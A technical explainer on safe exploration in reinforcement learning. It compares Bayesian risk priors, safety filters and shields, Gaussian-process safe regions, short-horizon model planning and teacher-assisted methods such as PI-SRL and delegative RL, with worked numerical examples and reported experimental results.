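$$\bar V = \sum_{i,b}\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial p_b^{ij}}\,\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial p_b^{ik}}\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_b^{ij},\,p_b^{ik}\big).$$

Here $p_b^{ij}$ is the probability that action $b$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. Each derivative measures how much the risk would change if that probability changed, and the covariance measures how uncertain the agent is about it. An uncertain probability therefore adds little to the variance if the risk barely depends on it.

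The agent combines the two into a cautious estimate,

$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}},$$

and allows an action only if $\Phi$ is within the risk limit. By Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity can exceed its mean, the agent can be at least $100C$% confident that the risk is no higher than $\Phi$.

Suppose the robot's prior for retreating from the edge is 8 for the middle, 1 for the edge and 1 for the pit. The mean risk of the next step is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.09. With $C = 0.9$, the cautious estimate is 0.37. After ten retreats, nine to the middle and one that left it at the edge, the mean is 0.05 and the cautious estimate is 0.19, or 0.10 if $C$ has fallen to 0.5 by then.

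$C$ falls towards zero as the agent visits a state more often, so the agent gradually accepts actions it is less sure about. But $C$ depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action. In a familiar state, the agent therefore adds almost no safety margin for an action it has never tried, and judges that action almost entirely by its mean risk.

If no action is within the limit, the agent enters a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk. Mitta and colleagues prove that the mean converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. A filter that blocks actions makes that condition harder to meet. The proof also doesn't cover the first visits, when the estimates come almost entirely from the prior.

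### Three priors on a slippery bridge

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe states. It can move in four directions or stay put. Each action works 96% of the time and otherwise moves the agent in another random direction. The agent can see two steps ahead, and an episode ends at the goal, in an unsafe state or after 400 steps.

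The experiment compared three priors. The uninformative prior gives every outcome the number 1, which implies that each action has a 20% chance of success. The weak prior gives 12 to the intended outcome and 1 to each of the others, which implies a 75% chance. The strong prior gives 96 to the intended outcome, and its expected probabilities are exactly right. The table shows averages over ten agents, along with an ordinary agent penalized for failures.

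| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Strong | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| None (ordinary agent with penalty) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

At a risk limit of 0.01, the agent with the accurate prior failed 14.4 times and the agent with the less accurate prior failed 0.5 times. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate prior gives the correct 1% chance of slipping from a neighbouring tile into an unsafe one, so the agent judged such tiles acceptable and used them regularly. The less accurate prior gives a 6.25% chance, and its agent took a path one tile further away. The agent with the accurate prior took about as much risk per step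 as its limit allowed, but it did so many times. With a limit of 0.0033, it failed only 1.1 times and crossed the bridge 421.3 times, almost as often as the other agent did with the much looser limit of 0.33.

The weak prior's error therefore happened to make up for a limit that was too loose. When the researchers added diagonal moves, the error greatly reduced crossings without reducing failures much. The weak prior spreads its belief over nine outcomes in that version, so it expects an action to work only 60% of the time. At the limit of 0.01, its agent crossed the bridge 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times, while the strong prior's agent crossed 391.7 times and failed 15.4 times.

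The uninformative prior did badly with the strict limit because every action near danger looked too risky. If one of five outcomes is unsafe, the estimated risk starts at 0.2, and it takes 95 safe trials of that action to bring the mean down to 0.01. As soon as the agent saw an unsafe state, it therefore went into safety mode and picked an action at random. If it stayed put and nothing happened, the estimated risk of staying fell from 0.2 to 0.17, while the others remained at 0.2. It then kept staying put until it slipped onto another tile. In one experiment, it visited a single tile far more often than any other for this reason.

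A second test used a small version of Pac-Man, with the uninformative prior and a limit of 0.33. An agent that looked three steps ahead failed 68 times in 275 episodes, and one that looked two steps ahead failed 77 times in 311. Each run stopped once the overall success rate passed 75%, so both agents failed in about 25% of episodes, and looking further ahead only helped the agent reach that rate sooner. An ordinary agent never won in 1,500 episodes. Even the three-step agent failed 68 times, because a Bayesian method with an uninformative prior still has to learn from failures.

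### How much evidence a prior is worth

The effect of a wrong prior is easiest to see with two outcomes, failure and safety. The Dirichlet distribution then becomes a Beta distribution. With a Beta$(a,b)$ prior, the expected risk of an action after $n$ trials and $k$ failures is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, an untried action has an expected risk of 0.01. If its true risk is 0.2 and failures occur at that rate, the estimate reaches 0.1 only after 90 trials, 18 of them failures: $(1+18)/(100+90) = 0.1$. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action until then.

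A safety margin based on the variance barely helps, because the variance comes from the same prior. With $C = 0.9$, the cautious estimate for the untried action is 0.04, still far below 0.2. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the probability that the risk is 0.2 or more is about one in four billion.

A prior can encode the same expected risk with less confidence. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 0.01, but it is equivalent to 10 trials of evidence instead of 100.

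| Prior | Expected risk before any trial | Cautious estimate ($C = 0.9$) | After one trial that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.67 |

With the weaker prior, a single failure on the first trial raises the estimate tenfold. The uniform prior has the opposite problem. Its expected risk starts at 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 blocks even perfectly safe actions. Five safe trials would bring the estimate down to 0.14, but the filter prevents the first one. (The cautious estimate of 1.37 isn't a possible probability. Cantelli's inequality doesn't use the fact that risk can't exceed 1.)

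An agent that started from the uniform prior and saw 98 safe trials would end up with Beta(1, 99). Designers who choose Beta(1, 99) as the prior are therefore claiming to know as much as they would have learned from those trials. That is reasonable if someone has made comparable trials with a similar machine. If they chose the prior because the action seemed fairly safe, the agent may need 18 failures to discover their mistake, but it can fail only once if failure is permanent.

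### Ruling out failure altogether

A filter can avoid estimating probabilities by checking only whether failure is possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) bases its theory on $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent safe forever, no matter how random events turn out. This set excludes irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$.

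A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It then has three parts:

- the agent stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however bad its policy is;
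- an algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges with the filter switched on;
- a policy that is nearly optimal with the filter is, when run through the same filter, equally close to the best policy that never fails.

The last part answers a common worry that filters limit what an agent can achieve. The proof treats the filter $\phi$ as part of the environment. Since the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, choosing freely among all actions $\mathcal{A}$ and letting the filter correct the choice is as good as choosing among the safe actions directly:

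$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big].$$

The two sides do not differ, so the long-run reward does not differ either. The theorem concerns the reward the agent eventually reaches, not how quickly it learns.

Filtering out unsafe actions protects the agent starting with the first step of training, but the filter has to classify actions correctly. If it allows an unsafe action, the safety guarantee fails. If it blocks a safe one, the agent stays safe but may never find the best policy.

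The theorem is also restrictive when transitions are random. In the three-state example, every action at the edge can end in the pit, so $\Omega^*$ contains only the middle of the floor and the filter allows only waiting. On Mitta and colleagues' bridge, even an agent that stays put can slip, and enough slips can take it from any tile to an unsafe one, so $\Omega^*$ is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is better suited to machines with bounded disturbances and a reliable way to stop.

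### Simulating a way out

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall. Both filters used the same learned fallback policy, meant to keep the car safe, but they switched to it under different conditions.

The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe the situation is and overrides the proposed action if the estimate is below a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a halt without a violation, because a stationary car in these tasks stays safe.

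The car had no violations in five runs of each task with the rollout-based filter. It had some with the value-based filter, but fewer than with CPO or with an ordinary SAC agent whose episodes ended at each violation. Rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster, probably because fast driving near a wall often leads to crashes, which the filter kept out of the agent's experience.

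The filters differ in what happens when a network is wrong. The filter that relies on a value network allows a dangerous action if the network overestimates safety. With the filter that simulates a fallback policy, a poor policy fails to stop in time in the simulation, so the filter rejects the proposed action. As long as the simulation is accurate, the car can still follow the route to a halt that the filter found when it last allowed an action, so a poor fallback policy reduces reward but doesn't cause a crash.

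Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback policy and its value network in a simulator for 2 million steps. As with a pretrained critic, the dangerous learning happened where failures were harmless. The violation counts cover only the later training on the tasks, 100,000 steps for the goal and 150,000 for the circle, so they don't show that the car could have learned safely from nothing. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's thresholds by running it with several settings and comparing the violations.

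The rollout-based filter also had a simulator that matched the car's environment. On a real road, errors in the simulation would directly affect the filter's decisions. A filter that simulates a dry road would let the car from the earlier example come within 40 metres of an obstacle at 80 km/h, even if the road is slippery and the car needs 62 metres to stop.

### Learning the model behind the filter

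If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn them while the safety filter is running. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a "shield", the usual name for a safety filter computed from a model. They assume that the designers know which states are safe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are.

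The agent counts the transitions it observes, and every 1,000 episodes a program uses the counts to calculate an interval for each unknown probability. The program then computes the shield from the least favourable probabilities within those intervals. In the default version, the shield allows an action if the agent could still avoid failure for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

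Before the first update, the intervals come from the prior alone. In most of the tests, almost every action looked unsafe at that stage, so the shield mostly relied on its rule for when no action qualifies as safe. Its only real information was the list of possible transitions.

Suppose the shield in the three-state example has such a list, and each unknown probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1. In the middle, waiting is certainly safe because it keeps the robot there, while approaching the edge could lead to the pit later. The shield therefore allows only waiting, which protects the robot well. At the edge, however, both actions could lead to the pit, and in the worst case both almost certainly do. The shield can't distinguish between them, so it allows the robot to walk on.

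A robot that only waits learns nothing about the edge. Brorholt and colleagues found that a cautious shield can block exploration in this way even where the actions are safe. They let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. In the example, this gives the robot a 92% chance of trying to approach the edge within 100 steps of waiting. When they restricted the random choices to actions the shield permitted, agents on two of the five test tasks no longer found the better routes. The drawback of ignoring the shield is that it doesn't control every action, even after the model has become accurate.

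The agent was still much safer than one trained without a shield. In most tasks, it had about as many violations during training as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. On a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, its final policy failed in 3.9% of episodes, compared with 4.5% with the true probabilities and 99.2% without a shield. It earned less reward than the agent with the true probabilities (8.27 compared with 19.86).

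The risk over a whole episode can exceed the 5% in the shield's rule. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes. The rule counts only future risk, so repeated small risks can add up, as in the 20 trips to the edge. The other aircraft also moved at random, and learning its behaviour took more data, so the shield often had no action that met its standard.

The shield's horizon also needs to be long enough. In one task, the agent first chose between two 100-step roads, a safe one and a more rewarding one on which it might slip. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, but it never failed with a horizon of 100 steps.

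Wider intervals make the shield more cautious, but the extra caution does not always help. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed frequency, gives intervals that contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence. For 90% confidence that the estimated probabilities of 1,000 transitions are all within 0.05 of their true values, the agent needs about 2,000 trials of each action involved. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use narrower intervals by default, without this guarantee. Caution can also keep the agent on a mediocre route. In the aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on the first route it learned, which looked safest because it had the narrowest intervals, although a safer route may have existed.

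More data can correct a wrong probability, but it can't add a transition that the model leaves out. If the designers forget that the robot can slip sideways into the pit, the method as described gives that slip a probability of zero, and the shield will allow the move even if the agent has very little data about it.

### Growing a safe area

The agent can avoid failures entirely if danger changes gradually and the agent can measure how close it is to danger. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, mentioned earlier for its rule that the agent must always be able to return, relies on such measurements. The paper gives every state a safety value, which the agent can measure with some noise when it visits the state, and counts a state as safe if its value is at least a threshold $h$. The agent starts in a small area it knows to be safe, and it knows exactly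 where each action leads.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. It turns the measurements so far into a range of likely safety values for each state. If $l(s')$ is the lower end of that range at a state $s'$ in the current safe area, the agent classifies another state $s$ as meeting the threshold when

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

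where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change. Suppose the lower end is 5 on the robot's tile, the threshold is 2, and the value can fall by at most 1 per tile. Every tile up to three steps away is then safe enough. The robot removes those it can't reach or return from safely. Among the rest, it picks the most uncertain tile from which a favourable measurement would extend the safe area, and takes the shortest safe path there.

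With high probability, this method explores everything the agent can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. It needs no failures to learn from, because each measurement gives more information than whether the agent failed. But it never reaches safe areas that the agent can get to only by crossing a dangerous one.

If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the method can lead the agent into danger while treating the move as certain to be safe. If the safety value can actually fall by 4 per tile, the next tile might have a value of 1, below the threshold, even though the robot has classified it as safe. A pit with a sharp edge is the extreme case, and the paper acknowledges that no method can guarantee safe exploration if the safety value jumps without warning. Later measurements don't remove such an error, because the algorithm combines each new range with all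 the earlier ones, so the lower end can rise but never fall, and the set of safe states never shrinks.

### Planning a few steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues, whose penalty formula appeared earlier, assume much less about the environment. The engineer supplies a function that identifies unsafe states, and the agent learns a model of how its actions change the state. The agent can then predict a fall it has never experienced, as long as the model predicts the movement and the function identifies the resulting state as unsafe.

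The approach assumes that failure soon follows the point of no return, so the agent only needs to predict a short way ahead. This helps because the agent's errors grow with each step when it feeds its own predictions back into its model.

In theory, the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst of them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

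Thomas and colleagues call a model calibrated if its set $\hat T(s,a)$ always includes the true next state. The values computed from such a model are never higher than the true ones. If at least one action is also worth at least as much as receiving the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever, the agent's preferred action is safe. Far from the recorded states, a calibrated model may have to include so many next states that no action meets this condition, and the theorem then does not guarantee safety.

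The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm used in the experiments, because that algorithm plans less cautiously. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and plans with the average of their predictions, since planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. Suppose four networks predict outcomes worth 10 and the fifth predicts a fall worth −20. The average is 4, so the agent prefers this action to a safe one worth 3. If it planned for the worst case, it would choose the safe action.

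In simulations of four walking and running robots, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or better than those of model-free methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, with far fewer violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

The algorithm looked 10 steps ahead in all these tests and based the penalty on that number. If failure can take longer, the lookahead is too short and the penalty is too low. The car that brakes too late at ten decisions per second crashes after 28 steps, so a 10-step simulation that starts when the crash becomes unavoidable ends before the impact. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the formula requires a penalty above 0.11 for a 10-step horizon and above 0.32 for a 28-step horizon. An agent with a penalty of 0.11 could prefer 28 steps of full reward followed by a crash to a safe path that earns nothing.

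The model also needs data before it can predict anything. The algorithm collects its first data with a random policy, before it trains the networks, so neither the short predictions nor the penalty can prevent a fall during those steps.

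## Can a teacher protect the agent until its risk estimates are good?

An agent with no records, no practice task and no reliable model can let a teacher choose its first actions. García and Fernández suggested this in 2015 as a remedy for the late risk detection they had criticised. The agent asks the teacher for help in unfamiliar states while its risk metric is still poor, and relies on the metric once it has been learned. The teacher may be a person or a simple control program, and doesn't have to be an expert at the task.

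### Unfamiliarity and learned risk

Written as a single rule, the agent hands over control in state $s$ if

$$d(s,B) > \theta \quad\text{or}\quad \hat\rho(s) \ge w,$$

where $d(s,B)$ is the distance from $s$ to the nearest state in the agent's memory $B$, $\hat\rho$ is the learned failure probability, and $\theta$ and $w$ are thresholds.

The distance test works from the first step, when the memory is empty and every state is unfamiliar. But it checks only the current state. A robot that drives across a familiar floor towards a pit gets no warning until it reaches an unfamiliar tile, and by then it may be unable to stop. A learned failure probability can trigger the warning several steps earlier, but only after the agent has collected enough data.

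García and Fernández left this combination for future research, and its weak point is the handover from the distance test to the risk estimate. When the robot first reaches a tile beside the pit, it asks for help and the teacher steers it away. On the next visit the tile is familiar, so the distance test no longer triggers a request for help, although one visit is very little evidence that a state is safe. The risk estimate is still 0 because the teacher has prevented every fall, so the robot is less protected on its second visit than on its first.

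The teacher's interventions could give the agent the warnings it lacks. In one method that García and Fernández describe, a person watching a robot pressed a joystick button to punish it and take control, then moved it to a better position. The robot learned from the button press, so it received a danger signal without having an accident.

An agent can also judge its own uncertainty without measuring distances. In one early method, the agent asked for help when the highest and lowest estimated values of its available actions were close together. This works badly in a maze, where most wrong turns add only a few extra steps. The actions' true values are similar almost everywhere, so the agent keeps asking even after it has learned the way.

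### PI-SRL

García and Fernández had already built an agent that uses the distance test alone. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* describes its algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). The agent keeps a case base, which is a list of states with an action and an estimated value for each. In each state, it looks up the nearest stored state. If the distance is within $\theta$, the agent treats the current state as known and uses the stored action. Otherwise the teacher acts. The researchers set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher performs the task.

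The agent first learns to copy the teacher. It starts with an empty case base and stores the teacher's action each time it reaches an unknown state. In a car-parking task, the teacher chose nearly every action at first and hardly any after 40 to 50 attempts, and the car never hit anything during this phase.

Asking the teacher for help worked much better than only recording its flights. In a helicopter simulation, an agent with 600,000 recorded steps from 100 of the teacher's flights crashed continually. PI-SRL, which could ask for help and stored at most 49,735 cases, copied the teacher without crashing. Small copying errors carry the helicopter into states that the teacher never enters when it flies alone. The recordings contain no suitable action for those states, but an agent that can ask the teacher gets one.

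The agent then tries to improve on the teacher by adding random noise to the actions it has stored. The standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, is called the risk parameter. If the noise takes the agent into an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent returns to a known one. The agent updates its case base only after episodes whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far, so that a crash doesn't spoil what it has learned.

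The helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in the wind for 6,000 steps. It crashed if it drifted more than 20 metres, tilted more than 30 degrees, or moved or rotated too fast. The teacher was safe but imprecise, with an average reward of about −78,000 per episode. Over 5,000 episodes in each of ten runs, PI-SRL with $\sigma = 0.0009$ never crashed and averaged about −36,000. With $\sigma = 0.009$ it averaged about −15,000, but it crashed a small number of times.

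The same experiments show how long the early phase can last without a teacher. The researchers adapted Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which learns a failure probability, and started it from the same safe case base. In the helicopter task, the method needed about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk function, and crashes became much rarer only after that. In the pole-balancing task, learning the risk function took about 6,000 episodes. In a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy, the agent failed too few times to learn the risk function at all. PI-SRL's designers ran this comparison themselves, so a better-tuned version of the rival method might have learned sooner.

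A teacher didn't always remove the early peak in failures. In pole-balancing runs with a high $\sigma$, PI-SRL failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so its early failure rate was about twice its later one. Some of the states it had copied from the teacher were so close to failure that a little noise could cause one. In the helicopter task, the known states were far from any limit, and the few crashes came later in training.

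The best behaviour can be close to danger. In the car-parking task, the best route passed near an obstacle, but the teacher took a long way round it. With the most successful setting, the agent hit the obstacle or a wall an average of 78.8 times in 500 attempts. With another setting it never hit anything, but it improved only slightly on the teacher.

García and Fernández also tested the helicopter with a bad initial case base. All the runs in this table used $\sigma = 0.009$.

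| Starting case base | Average reward per episode at the start | Result of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, no crashes | −13,940 | Slight improvement |
| Copied from the safe teacher, no crashes | −85,130 | Near-optimal, few crashes |
| Poor, occasional crashes | −91,724 | Near-optimal, more crashes |
| Very poor, crashes in nearly every episode | −108,548 | Some improvement, many crashes |

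With both bad case bases, most crashes came early. The distance test can't prevent them because it treats every state the agent knows as safe. The method assumes that no known state is a failure, but a case base from a policy that crashes leads the agent into known states right next to failure. García and Fernández suggest adding a way to detect when a known state leads directly to failure, which is what a learned risk metric is for.

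### Delegating to avoid traps

PI-SRL comes with no proof that failures will stay rare. An agent that learns alone can't have such a proof in general, as the earlier example of the two doors showed. Kosoy showed in 2019 that occasional help is enough to overcome this, under strong assumptions. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or delegate the step to a teacher, and it then sees both the teacher's action and the result. The proof assumes that:

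- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the agent has a finite list of $N$ possible worlds, each with a description of how the teacher would behave in it, and the real world is on the list;
- the teacher never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run;
- in every state, the teacher has a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

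Since the teacher never takes a harmful action, any action the teacher might take is safe. The algorithm draws one world at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that world for a fixed number of steps. Before each step, it checks whether the teacher might take the policy's action in every world still on the list. If not, it delegates to the teacher. After each observation, it updates its beliefs and removes any world that has become too improbable.

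The teacher takes the right door in one world and the left door in the other, so neither door passes the check. The agent delegates to the teacher and learns from the teacher's choice which world it is in.

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent effectively plans over about $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most like $H^{3/4}$ and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows at most like $H^{1/4}$. The average loss per step is at most a constant times

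$$\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\big)\,(\bar t+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. For ten worlds, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 9$, and ignoring the constant, the bound is informative only if $H$ exceeds about 320 million steps. The result therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, rather than how well an agent will do in a realistic amount of time.

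The teacher can be bad at the task as long as it is safe. Where every action is harmless, even a teacher that acts at random meets the conditions, and the agent still learns to earn nearly the best possible reward.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Outside small problems, nobody can list every possible world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with an assumption about similar situations. In its model, $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, given no earlier catastrophe. The product of these chances over all $T$ steps is the agent's chance of survival. The gap between the teacher's chance of survival and the agent's should shrink to zero as $T$ grows. This goal is stricter than sublinear regret, which only requires the average loss per step to shrink to zero.

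The agent never observes $\mu$. It learns only from the teacher's actions, and it can transfer them to other situations because of an assumption called local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the teacher's policy, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The teacher's advice for a situation $x'$ is almost as safe in a similar situation $x$, and the constant $L$ sets how quickly that advice becomes unreliable as $x$ gets further from $x'$.

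Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Suppose the situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from the correct action in the next. An agent that acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions has no advice for at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time there, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the construction that Plaut and colleagues use, with $L = 1$, each mistake adds 0.000025 to the risk on average. The agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000, although the teacher never fails. Plaut and colleagues prove that this happens to any agent whose share of questions tends to zero, unless there is further structure to learn.

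They therefore also assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. In their algorithm, a standard learning method queries the teacher at random times and uses the answers to predict the teacher's action. The agent follows the prediction only if the teacher has recommended the same action in a situation close enough to the present one. Otherwise, it asks the teacher. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the harm from each one.

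A parameter $\varepsilon$ controls the balance between questions and errors. The table applies the bounds to a million steps in one dimension, where $\varepsilon$ is also the distance at which the agent asks. It ignores logarithms and sets all constants to 1.

| $\varepsilon$ | Steps with a question | Extra risk of catastrophe compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | Up to 1 (no guarantee) |
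| 0.0001 | 11% | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 42% | 0.0001 |

In the middle row, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01. Making that risk a hundred times smaller takes about four times as many questions.

### Irreversible changes

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. An agent that also seeks reward has to consider how its actions change the states it will reach later. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether there is an algorithm for environments with traps, without resets or discounting, whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

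Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that a teacher can protect the agent if local generalisation holds and the teacher's policy belongs to a learnable class. The result holds even when the state space is infinite and the agent may never see the same state twice. They measure the agent's performance by regret, the difference between the teacher's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent falls into a trap, its regret therefore includes the reward it misses afterwards.

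The proof relies on the agent seeing only the teacher's answers. The agent's behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions based on the probabilities of moving between states. With these definitions, the guarantee roughly means that the agent's path stays close to the teacher's, so its reward is similar too.

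This appears to settle the 2024 problem, but only under those assumptions. The earlier impossibility result suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable. The guarantee also concerns regret relative to the teacher, so it only brings the agent up to the teacher's level, whereas Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a safe but mediocre teacher.

Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. In one dimension, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3% of the steps. With 12 dimensions, as in the helicopter task, it asks about 590,000, or 59%. It would need $10^{26}$ steps to bring the share to 10%. These figures again ignore constants, and they are worst cases. A helicopter that hovers near one point visits only a small part of its state space, so it might need far less help.

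Kosoy's agent rules out possible worlds, and the other two algorithms predict what the teacher would do. None of the three learns a risk metric, so their guarantees don't cover the later stage of García and Fernández's proposal, in which a learned failure probability replaces the teacher.

### Is the teacher safe?

All three proofs compare the agent with a teacher or rely on the teacher's judgement, so an unsafe teacher weakens or removes the protection. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe teacher exists for it.

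The teacher must be very reliable because the agent asks so often. A teacher who gives a fatal answer once in 1,000 times has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 answers. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate has to be about 1 in 100,000. Confirming such a rate would take about 300,000 tests without an error, by the rule of three.

Human teachers are also inconsistent. García and Fernández note that a teacher may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one later, or may change their mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning. The proofs assume that the teacher's policy is fixed. If a teacher steers the robot away from the pit one day and lets it pass close by the next, the agent can't tell whether the route is dangerous or the teacher was distracted. This also makes interventions less useful as danger labels, because a missing intervention would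 count as evidence of safety.

### Does the teacher know the state?

A teacher who is safe in ordinary conditions may not know what to do in the states a learning agent reaches. For example, a pilot who always hovers calmly may never have practised recovering from a steep tilt. PI-SRL only requires its teacher to be safer than random exploration in unknown states, whereas Kosoy requires safe advice in every state, which is much harder to guarantee.

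In one car-parking experiment, the agent copied its teacher while small random errors affected the steering. García and Fernández then tripled the size of these errors and switched off exploration. The car collided repeatedly, although the teacher still took over in every unknown state.

The agent also has to recognise which states are unfamiliar. Suppose a narrow pit separates two positions that are 60 cm apart. On the left side, the teacher advises driving left, but on the right side that action leads into the pit. An agent that treats positions within a metre as similar will also drive left from the right side, without asking the teacher. Plaut and colleagues (2025) address such cases by allowing any description of the state, not just physical position. In a good description, the two sides of the pit would be far apart. The agent needs only a measure of how unfamiliar a state is, but someone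 still has to make sure that this measure separates the two sides.

### Does help arrive in time?

In PI-SRL, the teacher has no influence until the agent crosses the distance threshold, and García and Fernández later warned that this may be too late. Their follow-up method, PR-SRL, gradually raises the probability of following the teacher as the agent moves away from known states. Another method averages the teacher's and the agent's proposed actions, which can be worse than either. For example, if the teacher proposes steering left around an obstacle and the agent proposes steering right, the average is to drive straight into it.

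Human reaction time adds to the delay. One method that García and Fernández describe pauses the agent for 1.5 seconds before each step so that a person can give advice. A car at 80 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. If the car needs another 31 metres to brake, the agent has to ask for help at least 64 metres before the obstacle. It therefore needs a way to predict the danger, which its own risk metric can't provide early in training.

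If the teacher decides when to step in, the agent doesn't have to recognise danger, but the teacher has to watch it constantly. García and Fernández point out that this may take too much time or money in practice.

### What does the help cost?

Letting the agent decide when to ask reduces the teacher's work, but early training still requires a lot of help. A person who needed one second per answer would spend almost 14 hours supplying the actions to fill PI-SRL's case base for the helicopter task. The experiments avoided this by using control programs as teachers. A pause of 1.5 seconds at every step would add two and a half hours to a single helicopter episode.

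The teacher also has to stay available after the early phase, even if the number of questions is sublinear. In the 2025 algorithm, the agent asks some of its questions at random, with the same probability at every step of a run of known length. For a million steps in one dimension, that is about one such question every 32 steps. The rate is lower for longer runs. If the length is unknown, the agent can restart with a longer planned run each time, so the rate drops in stages, but the total number of questions keeps growing.
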